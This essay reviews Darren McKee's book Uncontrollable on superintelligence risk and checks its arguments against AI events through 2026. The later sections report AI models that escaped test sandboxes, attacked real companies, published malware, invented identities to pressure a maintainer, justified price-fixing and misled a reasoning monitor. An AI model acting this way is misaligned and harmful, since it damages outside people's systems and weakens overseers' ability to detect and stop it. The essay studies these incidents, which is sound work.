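# Darren McKee's Uncontrollable: its case about artificial superintelligence and how it compares with events since 2023

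## What is Uncontrollable, and how was it received?

*Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World* introduces the dangers of advanced AI to readers with no technical background. Its author, Darren McKee, is a Canadian policy adviser and podcaster. The 354-page paperback came out on 17 November 2023, two weeks after the British government's AI Safety Summit. A Kindle edition followed within days, and by early December McKee had released an audiobook that he read himself.

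McKee came to AI from policy work. He had spent more than 15 years as a policy analyst and senior policy adviser, and he holds master's degrees in experimental psychology and public administration, according to the biography he gave Writers N Authors, a site that interviews writers. He also worked for a while as a foresight analyst. Foresight involves exploring several plausible futures to test one's assumptions, rather than forecasting the probability of a specific event. He hosts *The Reality Check*, a podcast about science and critical thinking, and in October 2023 he joined the board of advisers of AIGS Canada (AI Governance & Safety Canada), a network that works on AI policy. He has presumably left the board since, because the Foresight Institute's *Darren McKee* page describes the role in the past tense.

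Writers N Authors introduced McKee as an AI expert with years of experience in the field, but in his own biography on the same page he claimed only to have followed the field for years. Doppler, a local Ontario news site, ran a notice of the book titled *New beginner-friendly book on AI risk and safety*. In the only comment below it, a reader objected that McKee had no technical background in AI, science or engineering. That is fair about AI and engineering, but less so about science, given his psychology degree.

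In *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, McKee (2023) summarizes the book's argument that AI capabilities are rising rapidly, that people may not be able to fully align or control advanced systems, and that the uncertainty about all this is a reason to act now. He also wants the public to join the debate. On page 15 of the book, which he quotes in *Darren McKee's Shortform*, he warns readers who stay out of it that the small groups now steering AI "will decide your future for you".

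Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person. McKee's working definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that can do any intellectual task at expert human level or above. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor (*Uncontrollable*, 2025), noted that this definition is weaker than most. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their later bestseller on the same danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), have in mind a machine "smarter than humanity collectively", according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). A system could therefore meet McKee's definition and still fall well short of theirs.

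The other two terms are alignment, meaning whether an AI does what we want in the way we want, and control, meaning whether we can stop it if it doesn't. Some writers combine them, but McKee told Spencer Greenberg in an interview for Clearer Thinking, *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), that he separated them to make them easier to communicate. He argues that the serious danger arises only if both fail, since people could live with a misaligned system they could switch off.

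### Cookies, pizza and a phone

McKee wrote the book because he saw no up-to-date one that was entirely about AI safety and written for readers new to the subject. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) had all covered the danger, and McKee told Writers N Authors that he found the last two useful in his research. But all three came out before ChatGPT, and he wanted something for people who, as he put it to Greenberg, aren't even sure what AI is. He told readers who already followed the subject that they would find little new.

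The book has three parts. The first main chapter covers what human intelligence has achieved and barely discusses AI. Timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability) and risk get separate chapters, because a reader may accept that powerful AI is near and still doubt that it will do harm. Two chapters cover alignment, including one on why Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would not work, and another covers control. The last part covers what governments and individuals can do. McKee spends only about a paragraph on consciousness, reasoning that a virus does plenty of harm without being conscious. He does not include a fictional account of how an AI takeover might unfold.

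McKee looks for the general idea behind each worry in AI safety and opens the chapter on it with an experience nearly everyone has had. He uses baking cookies to illustrate the power of intelligence, since no other species has managed it. He uses the smartphone to illustrate control. You chose yours and use it as you like, but you could not easily do without one, refuse the user agreements, or keep it off the internet. He introduces risk with food poisoning.

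McKee uses two comparisons to explain different halves of the alignment problem. Four people trying to agree on a pizza illustrate the question of whose values an AI should follow. Tidying up before guests arrive, and stuffing the last of the mess into a closet, illustrates what researchers call reward hacking, where a system appears to meet its goal without actually doing so. Making a machine reliably do what even one person wants is hard too, and a newcomer who saw only the pizza example would think alignment was just a matter of getting people to agree.

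McKee tested his examples on acquaintances who knew nothing about the field, and he left out its jargon. He says the hardest passage in the book is the explanation of how image generators work. Each chapter ends with a list of key messages, a feature he had seen in *Life 3.0*.

The title is deliberately less cautious than the book. McKee told Clearer Thinking that he could have added a question mark, but that all knowledge is probabilistic and the bare word was the most direct way to convey how serious the problem is. He also pointed out that the subtitle refers to a threat, not a certainty. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued instead that a title and cover have to intrigue people, and that the heads of leading AI companies believe their product could lead to extinction, which is alarming regardless of the typography. He added that "the inside is more nuanced and cautious." The second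 defence is better, because the first would justify leaving the question mark off any title. He was more restrained with the artwork, keeping robot heads and glowing eyes off the cover.

### Who praised it, and who did not

No major newspaper or scholarly journal appears to have reviewed the book. The available responses come from endorsers, forums and blogs where AI risk was already a common concern, one student newspaper, and a few dozen readers on bookselling and rating sites. Many of the people responding had ties to McKee or to the cause of reducing AI risk.

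Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, calls the book "captivating, balanced and remarkably up-to-date" on its front cover. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk and that interviewed McKee at length two weeks after publication, in *Darren McKee on Uncontrollable Superintelligence* (2023). The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill called it the most accessible and engaging introduction to the risks of AI that he had read, according to Amazon's *Uncontrollable* page. MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among its main concerns, and McKee announced the book on the movement's forum. Endorsers like these can tell whether a book states the case correctly, but they are less useful for judging whether it would persuade someone new to the subject.

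The forum's members were pleased to have a book they could give to others. One, who organised AI safety groups in Australia, asked about a bulk discount. Another offered to send free copies to anyone who wanted one, and in *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee* called it the best introduction to AI risk for 2023/4. This member found the ending a bit disappointing, because McKee's reasons for hope amounted to uncertainty and the point that despair is counterproductive.

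In January 2025, McCluskey called Uncontrollable "by far the best introduction" for people who know little about AI. He thought its flaws, mostly overconfidence, made it perhaps 10% less valuable than an ideal book that nobody had written. He was already familiar with nearly everything in it, so his praise is partly a guess about how other readers would respond.

The reviewer for The Charlatan, the student newspaper of Carleton University in Ottawa, was probably closer to the reader McKee had in mind. The reviewer, who mentions a talk McKee gave at the university, found the book quick and clear but at times needlessly repetitive, mainly because of its lists of key messages. The reviewer called the developments it describes "genuinely terrifying" and treated the book as a call to action. The review's explanation of neural networks is muddled and ends with the network imitating the body. One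 review proves little, but this reviewer took in the book's alarm better than its account of how the technology works.

Sceptics were few, and two of them objected to the same comparison, in which McKee asks whether you would use a phone that had a 10% chance of blowing up. Zarathustra Goertzel, writing on Goodreads in February 2024, thought the book well written but its tone "very polarizing", because it treats anyone who does not act on the risk as having taken a side. Goertzel also found the metaphors off-base and called them "unpleasant emotional needling". In April 2025, a reader named inka thought the arguments clearly explained but said that the exploding phone and similar appeals often made the book less credible. Inka still finished it more open to the argument than before. A third reader, who liked the book, observed that it relies more on expert judgement than on reasoning from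 first principles. That was a sensible choice for a beginner's book, but it offers little to readers who distrust the experts.

McKee's *Uncontrollable* has good but few ratings on Goodreads. In April 2025 it had 52, of which 30 gave five stars and only four gave fewer than three. By July it had 60, with an average of 4.2 out of 5. If nobody changed an earlier score, the eight new ratings averaged about 3.75.

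The early reviews should be given somewhat less weight. The eight on the April page from the book's first three weeks are all warm, but six came from accounts that had reviewed no more than two books. One early reviewer disclosed being a friend of McKee's. A later one disclosed receiving a free audiobook, and a listener reviewing McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023) on Audible described him as a mentor. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a random reader in a bookshop would respond, though none of this makes the praise insincere.

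### The comparison with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a book for the general public. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. McKee reviewed it that year and judged it decent but not excellent, and not the best first book for a curious layperson. He acknowledged a possible conflict of interest. He wrote that he had badly wanted the new book to replace his own as the one to give people, but he believed *Uncontrollable* was still the better introduction.

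McKee complained partly that Yudkowsky and Soares's book was too short. Their audiobook is a little over six hours long and his is a little over ten, a difference he put at 40 to 60%. The difference in pages is smaller, with 354 in his book and 272 in one paperback edition of theirs. He thought their chapters ended when they had barely got started, and that someone hearing of the alignment problem for the first time needs to be walked through it. He would have made their book 15 or 20% longer. Commenters replied that longer books get fewer readers, and one guessed that adding a fifth more text would lose a fifth of the readers. McKee strongly disagreed, but conceded that nobody could test this.

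He also disliked the examples. Yudkowsky and Soares open many chapters with parables, some of them about aliens, and rely on evolution as an analogy for training an AI. McKee thought this would lose readers without a science background, while a book written for those readers would be unlikely to lose the scientists. The second claim is doubtful, because Goertzel, who knew the literature well enough to recommend two other books, was irritated by McKee's homely metaphors. Lay readers' tastes also vary. One commenter enjoyed the parables and found the history of leaded gasoline, which McKee had singled out for praise, among the most boring passages.

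His point about objections is the strongest of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares moved many of their replies to critics onto a website, which readers reach through a code printed at the end of each chapter, and McKee expected most people never to look. *Uncontrollable* addresses the obvious questions in the text, under headings such as "Can't we just shut it off?" Kraus, who had no stake in the matter, unintentionally gives McKee some support. Kraus repeatedly has to consult the online supplement to report how Yudkowsky and Soares answer their critics.

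McKee also disagreed with the proposal in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) to halt AI development. He asked for someone else to compare the two books, but seems to have received only scattered remarks. One commenter who had read both still thought *Uncontrollable* was probably the best overview for a general audience. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a forum essay, called IABIED's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for that audience, though the book's thesis did not persuade the essayist. The essay's opening does not mention McKee. *Books about AI safety*, an introductory reading list from the education project AISafety.info, once put McKee's book first, as the latest introduction for laypeople. A later version, *What are some good books about AI safety?*, puts Yudkowsky and Soares first and McKee second, apparently because the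 list runs from newest to oldest.

*Uncontrollable* has reached far fewer readers than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the publisher's blurb on Apple Books, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a New York Times bestseller and one of the year's best books as selected by The New Yorker and The Guardian. The listing for *Uncontrollable* advertises a number one spot on Amazon's Canadian site, but by May 2024 the Kindle edition ranked about 824,000th in the American store. McKee attributed the difference to his lack of name recognition, an existing following and institutional support, and said that people who do read the book seem to like it.

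## Why did McKee think superintelligence could resist control, and what has happened since?

McKee thinks advanced AI becomes dangerous only when three conditions occur together: progress is fast enough to leave little time for repairs, alignment remains unsolved, and people cannot stop a system that misbehaves. He told Clearer Thinking that solving any of these major problems would help considerably with the others. People would have little need for an off switch if a machine reliably did what they wanted, and slower progress would give them more time to work on both alignment and control.

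McKee's argument has many parts, so a sceptic can attack it in several places. But McKee is too generous in suggesting that one solution would almost be enough. Perfect control would prevent accidents, but it would also make it easier for someone to become a dictator. When Greenberg asked him whether a company could use a billion obedient AIs to control the world, McKee said he worried about that too. Even if an AI does what its maker wants, people still have to decide whose wishes should count, and he pointed out that nobody elected Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to make that decision.

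### Loopholes and laws

McKee's case on alignment starts from the fact that engineers write a learning algorithm and the AI then does most of the learning on its own. He told Writers N Authors that, as a result, no one can say precisely why ChatGPT gives the answer it does. Developers try to make the finished system safer, but other people can easily undo that work or prompt the system to give answers it is not supposed to give.

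A system trained toward a goal may also meet it in a way nobody intended. McKee's example is a program told to play Tetris without losing. A player loses when the blocks pile up to the top of the screen, so the program paused the game and left it paused. McKee said people don't expect machines to behave "like lawyers looking for loopholes". His host who stuffs the last of the mess into a closet does much the same thing, though the host knows what the guests would think of the closet, and the program had no concept of anyone wanting a game.

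McKee calls the laws that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's stories "not even remotely viable" as a way to control a machine. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. He asks, for example, whether a robot could perform surgery under them, since cutting into a patient causes injury before it does any good.

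McCluskey thinks McKee is mistaken about this kind of case. He wrote in January 2025 that current models have enough common sense to answer the surgery question wisely, and that they understand the Three Laws better than 90% of people do. Five years earlier, he had worried that engineers would have to program something like the laws into machines before the machines were smart enough to understand them. He no longer expects that, and he thinks the laws are close enough to workable that people will be tempted to use them.

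He finds them frightening for another reason. An AI that took the clause about inaction seriously would redirect most of the world's resources from things like beer and skiing to curing cancer and depression. Obedience ranks below preventing harm, so nobody could order it to stop. McCluskey tried the idea on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and persuaded it to predict that well over 90% of rich countries' GDP would go to reducing harm. He wondered whether Claude was telling him what he wanted to hear. He would instead rank obeying orders above avoiding harm.

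McCluskey is right about surgery, but his own example, a robot that understands the First Law perfectly and takes over the economy to comply, supports McKee's conclusion better than McKee's does. Smarter robots will make that problem worse, even though they will no longer misunderstand the law. McCluskey says McKee does an "almost adequate" job of explaining this problem. He also has a doubt that McKee does not address, which is that a model told to obey the laws still has other pressures on its goals from training, and AI companies may not care enough to resolve the conflicts.

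McKee sees three ways in which misalignment could do harm. The first is accident, which is the Tetris problem with higher stakes. The second is misuse by people with bad intentions, for example to spread misinformation or make bioweapons. The third is power-seeking, in which a capable and autonomous system manipulates people, makes money for itself or copies itself. As early signs, he told Writers N Authors that AI could already win at poker, which takes some grasp of how people think, and that AI systems had behaved manipulatively in simulated settings. This was thin evidence for power-seeking, since bluffing at cards doesn't show that a program seeks influence outside the game. McKee does not try to settle whether AIs really have goals, because his argument only needs them to act as if they do.

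### Why not just turn it off?

McKee expects people to give up control willingly at first. They will like what AI does for them, and companies and governments will profit from building it into office software, personal assistants, weapons and surveillance. Then, as with the phone, society will reorganize around the technology until backing out is too difficult.

McKee uses the internet as a comparison to answer readers who would simply switch off a dangerous AI. Hospitals, city services and global commerce rely on the internet, and it has no off switch. To create one, countries and businesses would have to agree on when to use it, and then act on that agreement quickly. The switch would also be an ideal target for terrorists, which is a good reason never to build it. McKee thinks AI could become similarly hard to switch off. An advanced model might run on servers in many countries, each with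 its own laws and willingness to act. He acknowledged that this was not yet the case in 2023.

Greenberg objected that the internet does not work against the people who run it, while an intelligent agent might have reasons of its own to subvert them. McKee agreed, calling his comparisons "mental stepping stones" and saying that this difference was a reason to worry more. That is true, but it also limits what the comparisons with the phone and the internet can show. They explain why people might not want to switch an AI off, but not whether an AI could prevent it, as the book's title implies it could.

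McKee's argument relies on speed and insight. An AI might act faster than people can respond, and it might understand the world in ways they do not. He gives the example of the discovery that Wi-Fi signals can reveal where people are in a room. Nobody could have guarded against that before someone discovered it, and a more insightful machine might discover much more. He also compares readers with themselves at age four, when they could not have imagined what they would be able to do as adults.

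McCluskey adds that competition between armies could lead people to give up control. A military that waits for human approval will react too slowly to fight a more automated one, so commanders may hand over control even if they don't trust the machine at all. In effect, he judged McKee's analysis of control "not quite conclusive" but more than enough to presume danger. That seems fair, since the argument was about machines that did not exist.

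McKee discussed much of this with Gus Docker, host of the Future of Life Institute podcast, in an interview published on 1 December 2023. They spent about 12 minutes on AI goals and a "virus analogy", 11 on the speed of AI cognition, and 13 on autonomy and narrow AI, meaning AI built for a limited range of tasks. They also spent nine minutes on whether AIs will seek to preserve themselves and two and a half on whether alignment has a single unified solution.

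### From misalignment to extinction

McCluskey also complains that McKee doesn't quite explain how misalignment leads to extinction. If he had only the book to go on, he would expect people to live safe but mediocre lives, like the pampered passengers in the film *WALL-E*, and he would be confused about why experts were talking about extinction. He mostly forgives the omission because he thinks few near-term decisions depend on whether AIs will treat people as pets or as humans treated the Neanderthals.

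McKee left out the details because, as he told Greenberg, each one makes a scenario less likely to come true. He also said that listeners struggle to grasp a scenario without any details, so he uses a chess analogy as a compromise. He would certainly lose to the world's best chess program, though he could not say how.

The chess comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands to know exactly how an AI would win. But a chess program is designed to be an opponent, and McCluskey wanted to know why an AI would become humanity's opponent at all, and why the result would be death rather than a dull retirement. McCluskey may also be too forgiving, because a reader deciding how much progress to give up for safety would surely accept a bigger sacrifice to avoid extinction than to avoid the idle life shown in *WALL-E*.

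### What AI models did during tests in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed that AI models had gone after real outside targets during cybersecurity tests. The incidents allow a check on some steps in McKee's argument, though at a much lower level of capability. None of the models was a superintelligence, and none escaped human control in his sense.

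On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions this earlier disclosure alongside Anthropic's own. McKee asks "Can't we keep it in a box?" in one of his headings, and in this case the test environment failed to contain the models.

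In four separate incidents at Anthropic, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected from the start. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the task, it usually kept attacking.

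In September, Anthropic withdrew its initial description of the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It now blames the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and their willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

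This supports McKee's account of alignment, especially his worry about accidents. Like the Tetris program, the models pursued an assigned goal by means nobody intended, but unlike the program, they knew enough to see what was wrong. In a milder example from Anthropic, a model called Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. McCluskey was right that models now have common sense, but he still had doubts about what happens when a rule competes with the other pressures on a model. That problem has turned out to matter more than the surgery question.

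The evidence for power-seeking is weaker. Mythos 5 looked for money, but only to pay for something it needed for the task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal anything or evade oversight in any of the four incidents. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a machine that seeks power for its own sake, although the break-ins may have been just as serious for the owners of the affected systems.

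### The British case

The UK institute's case looks worse on this point. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), so nobody could blame a misconfiguration. They had also turned off the filters against cyber misuse (Lagonsin, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, 2026). The institute ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that in ten of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

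In the worst of them, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute knew of no real-world harm, but according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it had never before seen a model deceive a real person so severely without being told to. McKee lists manipulating people among power-seeking behaviours. Here too, though, the model was working on a challenge that the testers had set.

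None of these cases tests McKee's argument about dependence, because nobody relied on the models and nothing prevented anyone from ending a run. Control failed in a more ordinary way. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its records afterwards, and it did not identify a January incident until August. People are unlikely to use an off switch if they don't know there is a problem. McKee emphasised people's reluctance to shut a system down, and on this evidence he could have said more about their failure to notice when they should.

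Greenberg's objection has some force here as well. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact. This monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. The internet has no reasoning that could mislead a monitor in this way. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, so the test shows a weakness in one safeguard but does not prove that monitoring fails.

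### Is alignment getting easier?

Newer models show signs of progress. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for the real world.

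Even so, the drop is evidence that alignment is not hopeless, and McKee never claimed it was. He told Greenberg that an unsolved problem need not be unsolvable. But researchers can train against a failure only once they have identified it and can measure it. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models, yet its checks before release did not reveal that they had become this severe. Greenberg raised nearly the same problem with McKee in 2023, when he worried that tests that worked on one generation of AI would stop working on the next. McKee replied that hard-to-anticipate leaps in capability were a primary concern and part of why he wrote the book.

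The 2026 evidence therefore supports the claim that developers can make a known fault rarer but cannot yet tell with any confidence which faults a new model has. This is narrower than the claim that "nobody knows how to align AI". Anthropic has added tests based on these incidents, and it thinks its testing probably still has other gaps.

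## How soon and how dangerous did McKee expect superintelligence to be, and how do the forecasts stand?

According to McCluskey, McKee predicts near the start of the book that ASI will arrive in ten years, but later, after defining it as AI that works at expert level, he says it may take ten years or thirty. Counting from the book's publication in November 2023, ten years would be late 2033 and thirty would be late 2053.

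### Ten years or thirty

McKee's earlier and later forecasts use different definitions. McCluskey quotes the first as "more intelligent than most of us", which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. The second, McKee's working definition, is much harder to meet because it covers any intellectual task. A system that outdid every mathematician and programmer would still fall short if it was, say, a mediocre judge of legal strategy. It makes sense to be less sure when the second kind of AI will arrive, but McCluskey reads the change as ordinary hedging and thinks it reflects experts' uncertainty fairly well.

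McCluskey adds that McKee clearly means an AI that might be powerful enough to destroy the world. Such an AI could arrive earlier or later than either definition implies. It might be extremely dangerous even if it were bad at a few things experts do well, as long as it didn't need those skills. The expert-level definition is the best one to judge McKee by, because he settled on it and it is the easiest to check.

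A forecast of "ten years" is also hard to score without a probability. It is unclear, for example, whether ASI arriving in 2036 would make McKee wrong. He was more specific in an interview for London Futurists' *What is your p(doom)?* (2024), where he gave the date by which he thought ASI was 50% likely to exist. He also gave his p(doom), the probability he assigned to ASI proving catastrophic for humanity. The published summary of the episode mentions both estimates but doesn't include the date or the probability.

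### Whose 10% is it?

A review in The Charlatan quotes the book's chapter "Artificial Superintelligence Is A Risk To Humanity" as giving a "10 percent chance" of human extinction from advanced AI. The review attributes the figure to McKee but also connects it with experts' risk assessments, so it isn't clear whose estimate it is.

The 10% figure probably comes from a survey. Tegmark (2023) wrote that half of AI researchers put the probability of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more, so the number was already in circulation the year McKee's book came out. McKee also told Clearer Thinking that he used expert surveys as evidence about risk. In the same interview, he spoke hypothetically of "a one to five, maybe 10 percent chance of great harm", which suggests he had no settled estimate of 10% for extinction.

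If the 10% figure is a survey median, it means only that half the researchers gave 10% or more and the other half gave less. A reader could easily mistake it for a view shared by the whole profession.

Prominent people have since given similar numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20%, and Elon Musk has given figures as high as 20%. After reading McKee's book, McCluskey rethought alignment and lowered his estimate for this century from 15% to 12%, while raising his probability of a safe but disappointing future to 10%.

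These estimates are less alike than they look. Hubinger's covers ten years and McCluskey's seventy-five, so Hubinger is far more worried. Some people also use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which warns that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

### Reading weak signals

Greenberg told McKee that he too discusses timelines separately from risk, and that he usually starts with the danger. He asks people to imagine an AI that does some job as well as 99% of the people in it and to consider what would follow. He only later asks when such an AI might exist.

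For evidence on both timing and danger, McKee looked at expert surveys, such as the researcher Katja Grace's, and the views of leading figures in the field, including those who weren't worried. For dates he also used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. In December 2023 he summarised its forecast for AGI as 2030 or earlier, depending on how strictly the question defined AGI. He considered none of these sources definitive. Insurers can price car policies from records of millions of accidents, but there are no records of earlier superintelligences. McKee said that "everyone is kind of guessing", though he thought some guesses were better than others.

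That is a fair description, but the signals are not fully independent, because people who forecast on Metaculus read the surveys and listen to the leading figures. If all three signals point to the same decade, that is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

McKee uses the history of flight to show how wrong predictions can be. In his telling, The New York Times predicted that a flying machine was one to ten million years away, and the Wright brothers flew two months later. One of the brothers had said in 1901 that flight would take another 50 years. These stories are a good reason for humility, but they are about a technology that did arrive. Someone could find equally embarrassing predictions about technologies that were repeatedly expected soon and didn't arrive.

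His other example, the pandemic, works better. The Economist's year-ahead magazine, published in late 2019, did not mention a pandemic in its forecasts for 2020. Yet epidemiologists had been saying for some time that one would come eventually. They were right about the danger even though they couldn't predict when it would arrive, a possibility people miss if they treat timing and risk as one question.

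McKee supplements these forecasts with foresight exercises. In one, readers suppose that AGI arrived in ten years, then in twenty, then in thirty, and ask each time what must have happened along the way and what people should have done beforehand. McKee also asks readers to imagine being told in 2006 that within 15 years people would get free marijuana for being vaccinated in a pandemic. This happened in Washington State, though it would have sounded ridiculous at the time.

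Greenberg asked how anyone could separate the likely scenarios from the barely possible ones. McKee offered no real method beyond studying history and trends, and he conceded that foresight doesn't lead to obvious policies. This is a serious limitation for his purposes. Foresight can persuade someone that ASI in ten years is possible, but deciding how much to spend preparing for it requires some idea of how probable it is.

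### The case for starting early

McKee argues that uncertainty does not justify waiting, because someone who does nothing out of uncertainty acts the same way as someone who is sure there is no problem. He also argues that the world usually takes years or decades to organise against a threat, so if preparing for ASI takes 10 to 20 years, people need to start now even if ASI is that far away.

The latest safe starting date is the year of arrival minus the years of preparation. Here are the results for McKee's two dates:

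| ASI arrives in | Start by, if preparation takes 10 years | Start by, if preparation takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 2023 | 2013 |
| 2053 | 2043 | 2033 |

The argument depends on how seriously one takes the ten-year forecast. If that forecast is right, the world had no time to spare when the book came out and may already have been a decade late in starting to prepare. Under the thirty-year forecast, preparation could have waited until at least 2033.

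Suppose ASI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2053, and that ten years of preparation would cut the chance that it causes extinction from 10% to 5%. (These probabilities are only for illustration.) If people start preparing in 2023, the risk is 5% whichever date is right. If they wait until 2033, the risk is 10% if ASI arrives that year and 5% if it arrives in 2053, for an average of 7.5%. Waiting adds 2.5 percentage points, or 200 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

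With an initial risk of 1% instead of 10%, waiting would still result in 20 million expected deaths. So a much lower estimate still justifies doing something, but only a tenth of the sacrifice. An argument that works at almost any probability is also suspicious, because anyone with a sufficiently terrible story could make the same calculation. McKee therefore needs independent reasons to think that the risk is substantial, and a survey of people who are guessing provides only weak ones. The models that attacked real companies during tests in 2026 are better evidence that the danger deserves attention, though nobody can turn those attacks into a percentage.

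McKee's estimate that preparation would take 10 to 20 years is also a guess. He supported it by saying that the world was no better prepared for another pandemic, even after living through one. Greenberg replied that he wasn't sure McKee believed that, and McKee conceded that the picture was mixed. If preparation takes only five years, people could have waited until 2028 even under the earlier forecast. Starting early can also mean preparing for the wrong problem. McCluskey used to worry that engineers would have to program rules into machines too stupid to understand them. That worry has largely gone away, so any work that addressed only that problem has lost most of its value.

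Greenberg also argued that nobody can look into every problem, so it makes sense to stick with the default on most of them. McKee agreed that this was fair and said he didn't want to condemn anyone, but he maintained that people's behaviour still supports one policy or another. That is true of every cause. Someone who ignores AI to work on malaria supports inaction on AI only in the sense that a full-time AI safety researcher supports inaction on malaria. McKee, who buys malaria nets himself, accepts that all problems compete with one another.

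He makes a similar mistake when he says that AI policies would be worth trying even with a 10% chance of working, because the only alternative is not to try at all. This overlooks the option of trying something else. His claim about neutrality shows that doing nothing is a choice, but to show that it is a bad one he needs the calculation about probabilities and preparation time.

Greenberg's objection is weaker against governments, which can assign some people to AI without abandoning everything else. In July 2026, Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, made a more useful version of McKee's argument. He imagined a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start earthworks that will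 protect it if there is time to finish them, rather than choose whichever date it likes.

### What AI could do by December 2026

AI has advanced quickly in mathematics since the book came out. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. AI then helped to settle many more questions. By early December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025, in the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

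AI has also taken over much of the work of writing software. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. A generous judge might say AI already meets McKee's first definition, "more intelligent than most of us".

It does not meet the second. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because a model can write every line of a change that an engineer had to specify and correct. But specifying and correcting are part of an expert engineer's job, and for most changes the models could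 not do the whole job alone.

AI has also been poor at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have done little better than guessing, but it probably did worse than the humans.

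In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The models show no sign of the improvement seen in mathematics over the same months, but 92 pairs of proposals are too few to show that they are getting worse at this task, or to support much of a conclusion about AI in general. Still, McKee's definition covers any intellectual task, so a single task that experts clearly do better is enough to show that AI has not met it.

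### Where the forecasts stand

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will acquire this sort of judgement. Ord thinks the recent leaps are concentrated in subjects like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check answers, so a model can practise over and over. Most work can't be checked this way, and he says an AI that learned to run a café by the same method would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

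Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks people overstate this obstacle. Companies already train models on critiques written by other models, and he expects some of the planning skill that models learn from coding and proofs to carry over to other work. The results on research proposals support Ord so far, but Irving's claim is about what the next few years of training will achieve.

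Their dates differ accordingly. Irving said in 2026 that he expected full-blown superintelligence in roughly two to three years (around 2028 or 2029), though he allowed that it could take 10 to 20. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred years from now, so he thinks "we don't know" is a better summary than any single year.

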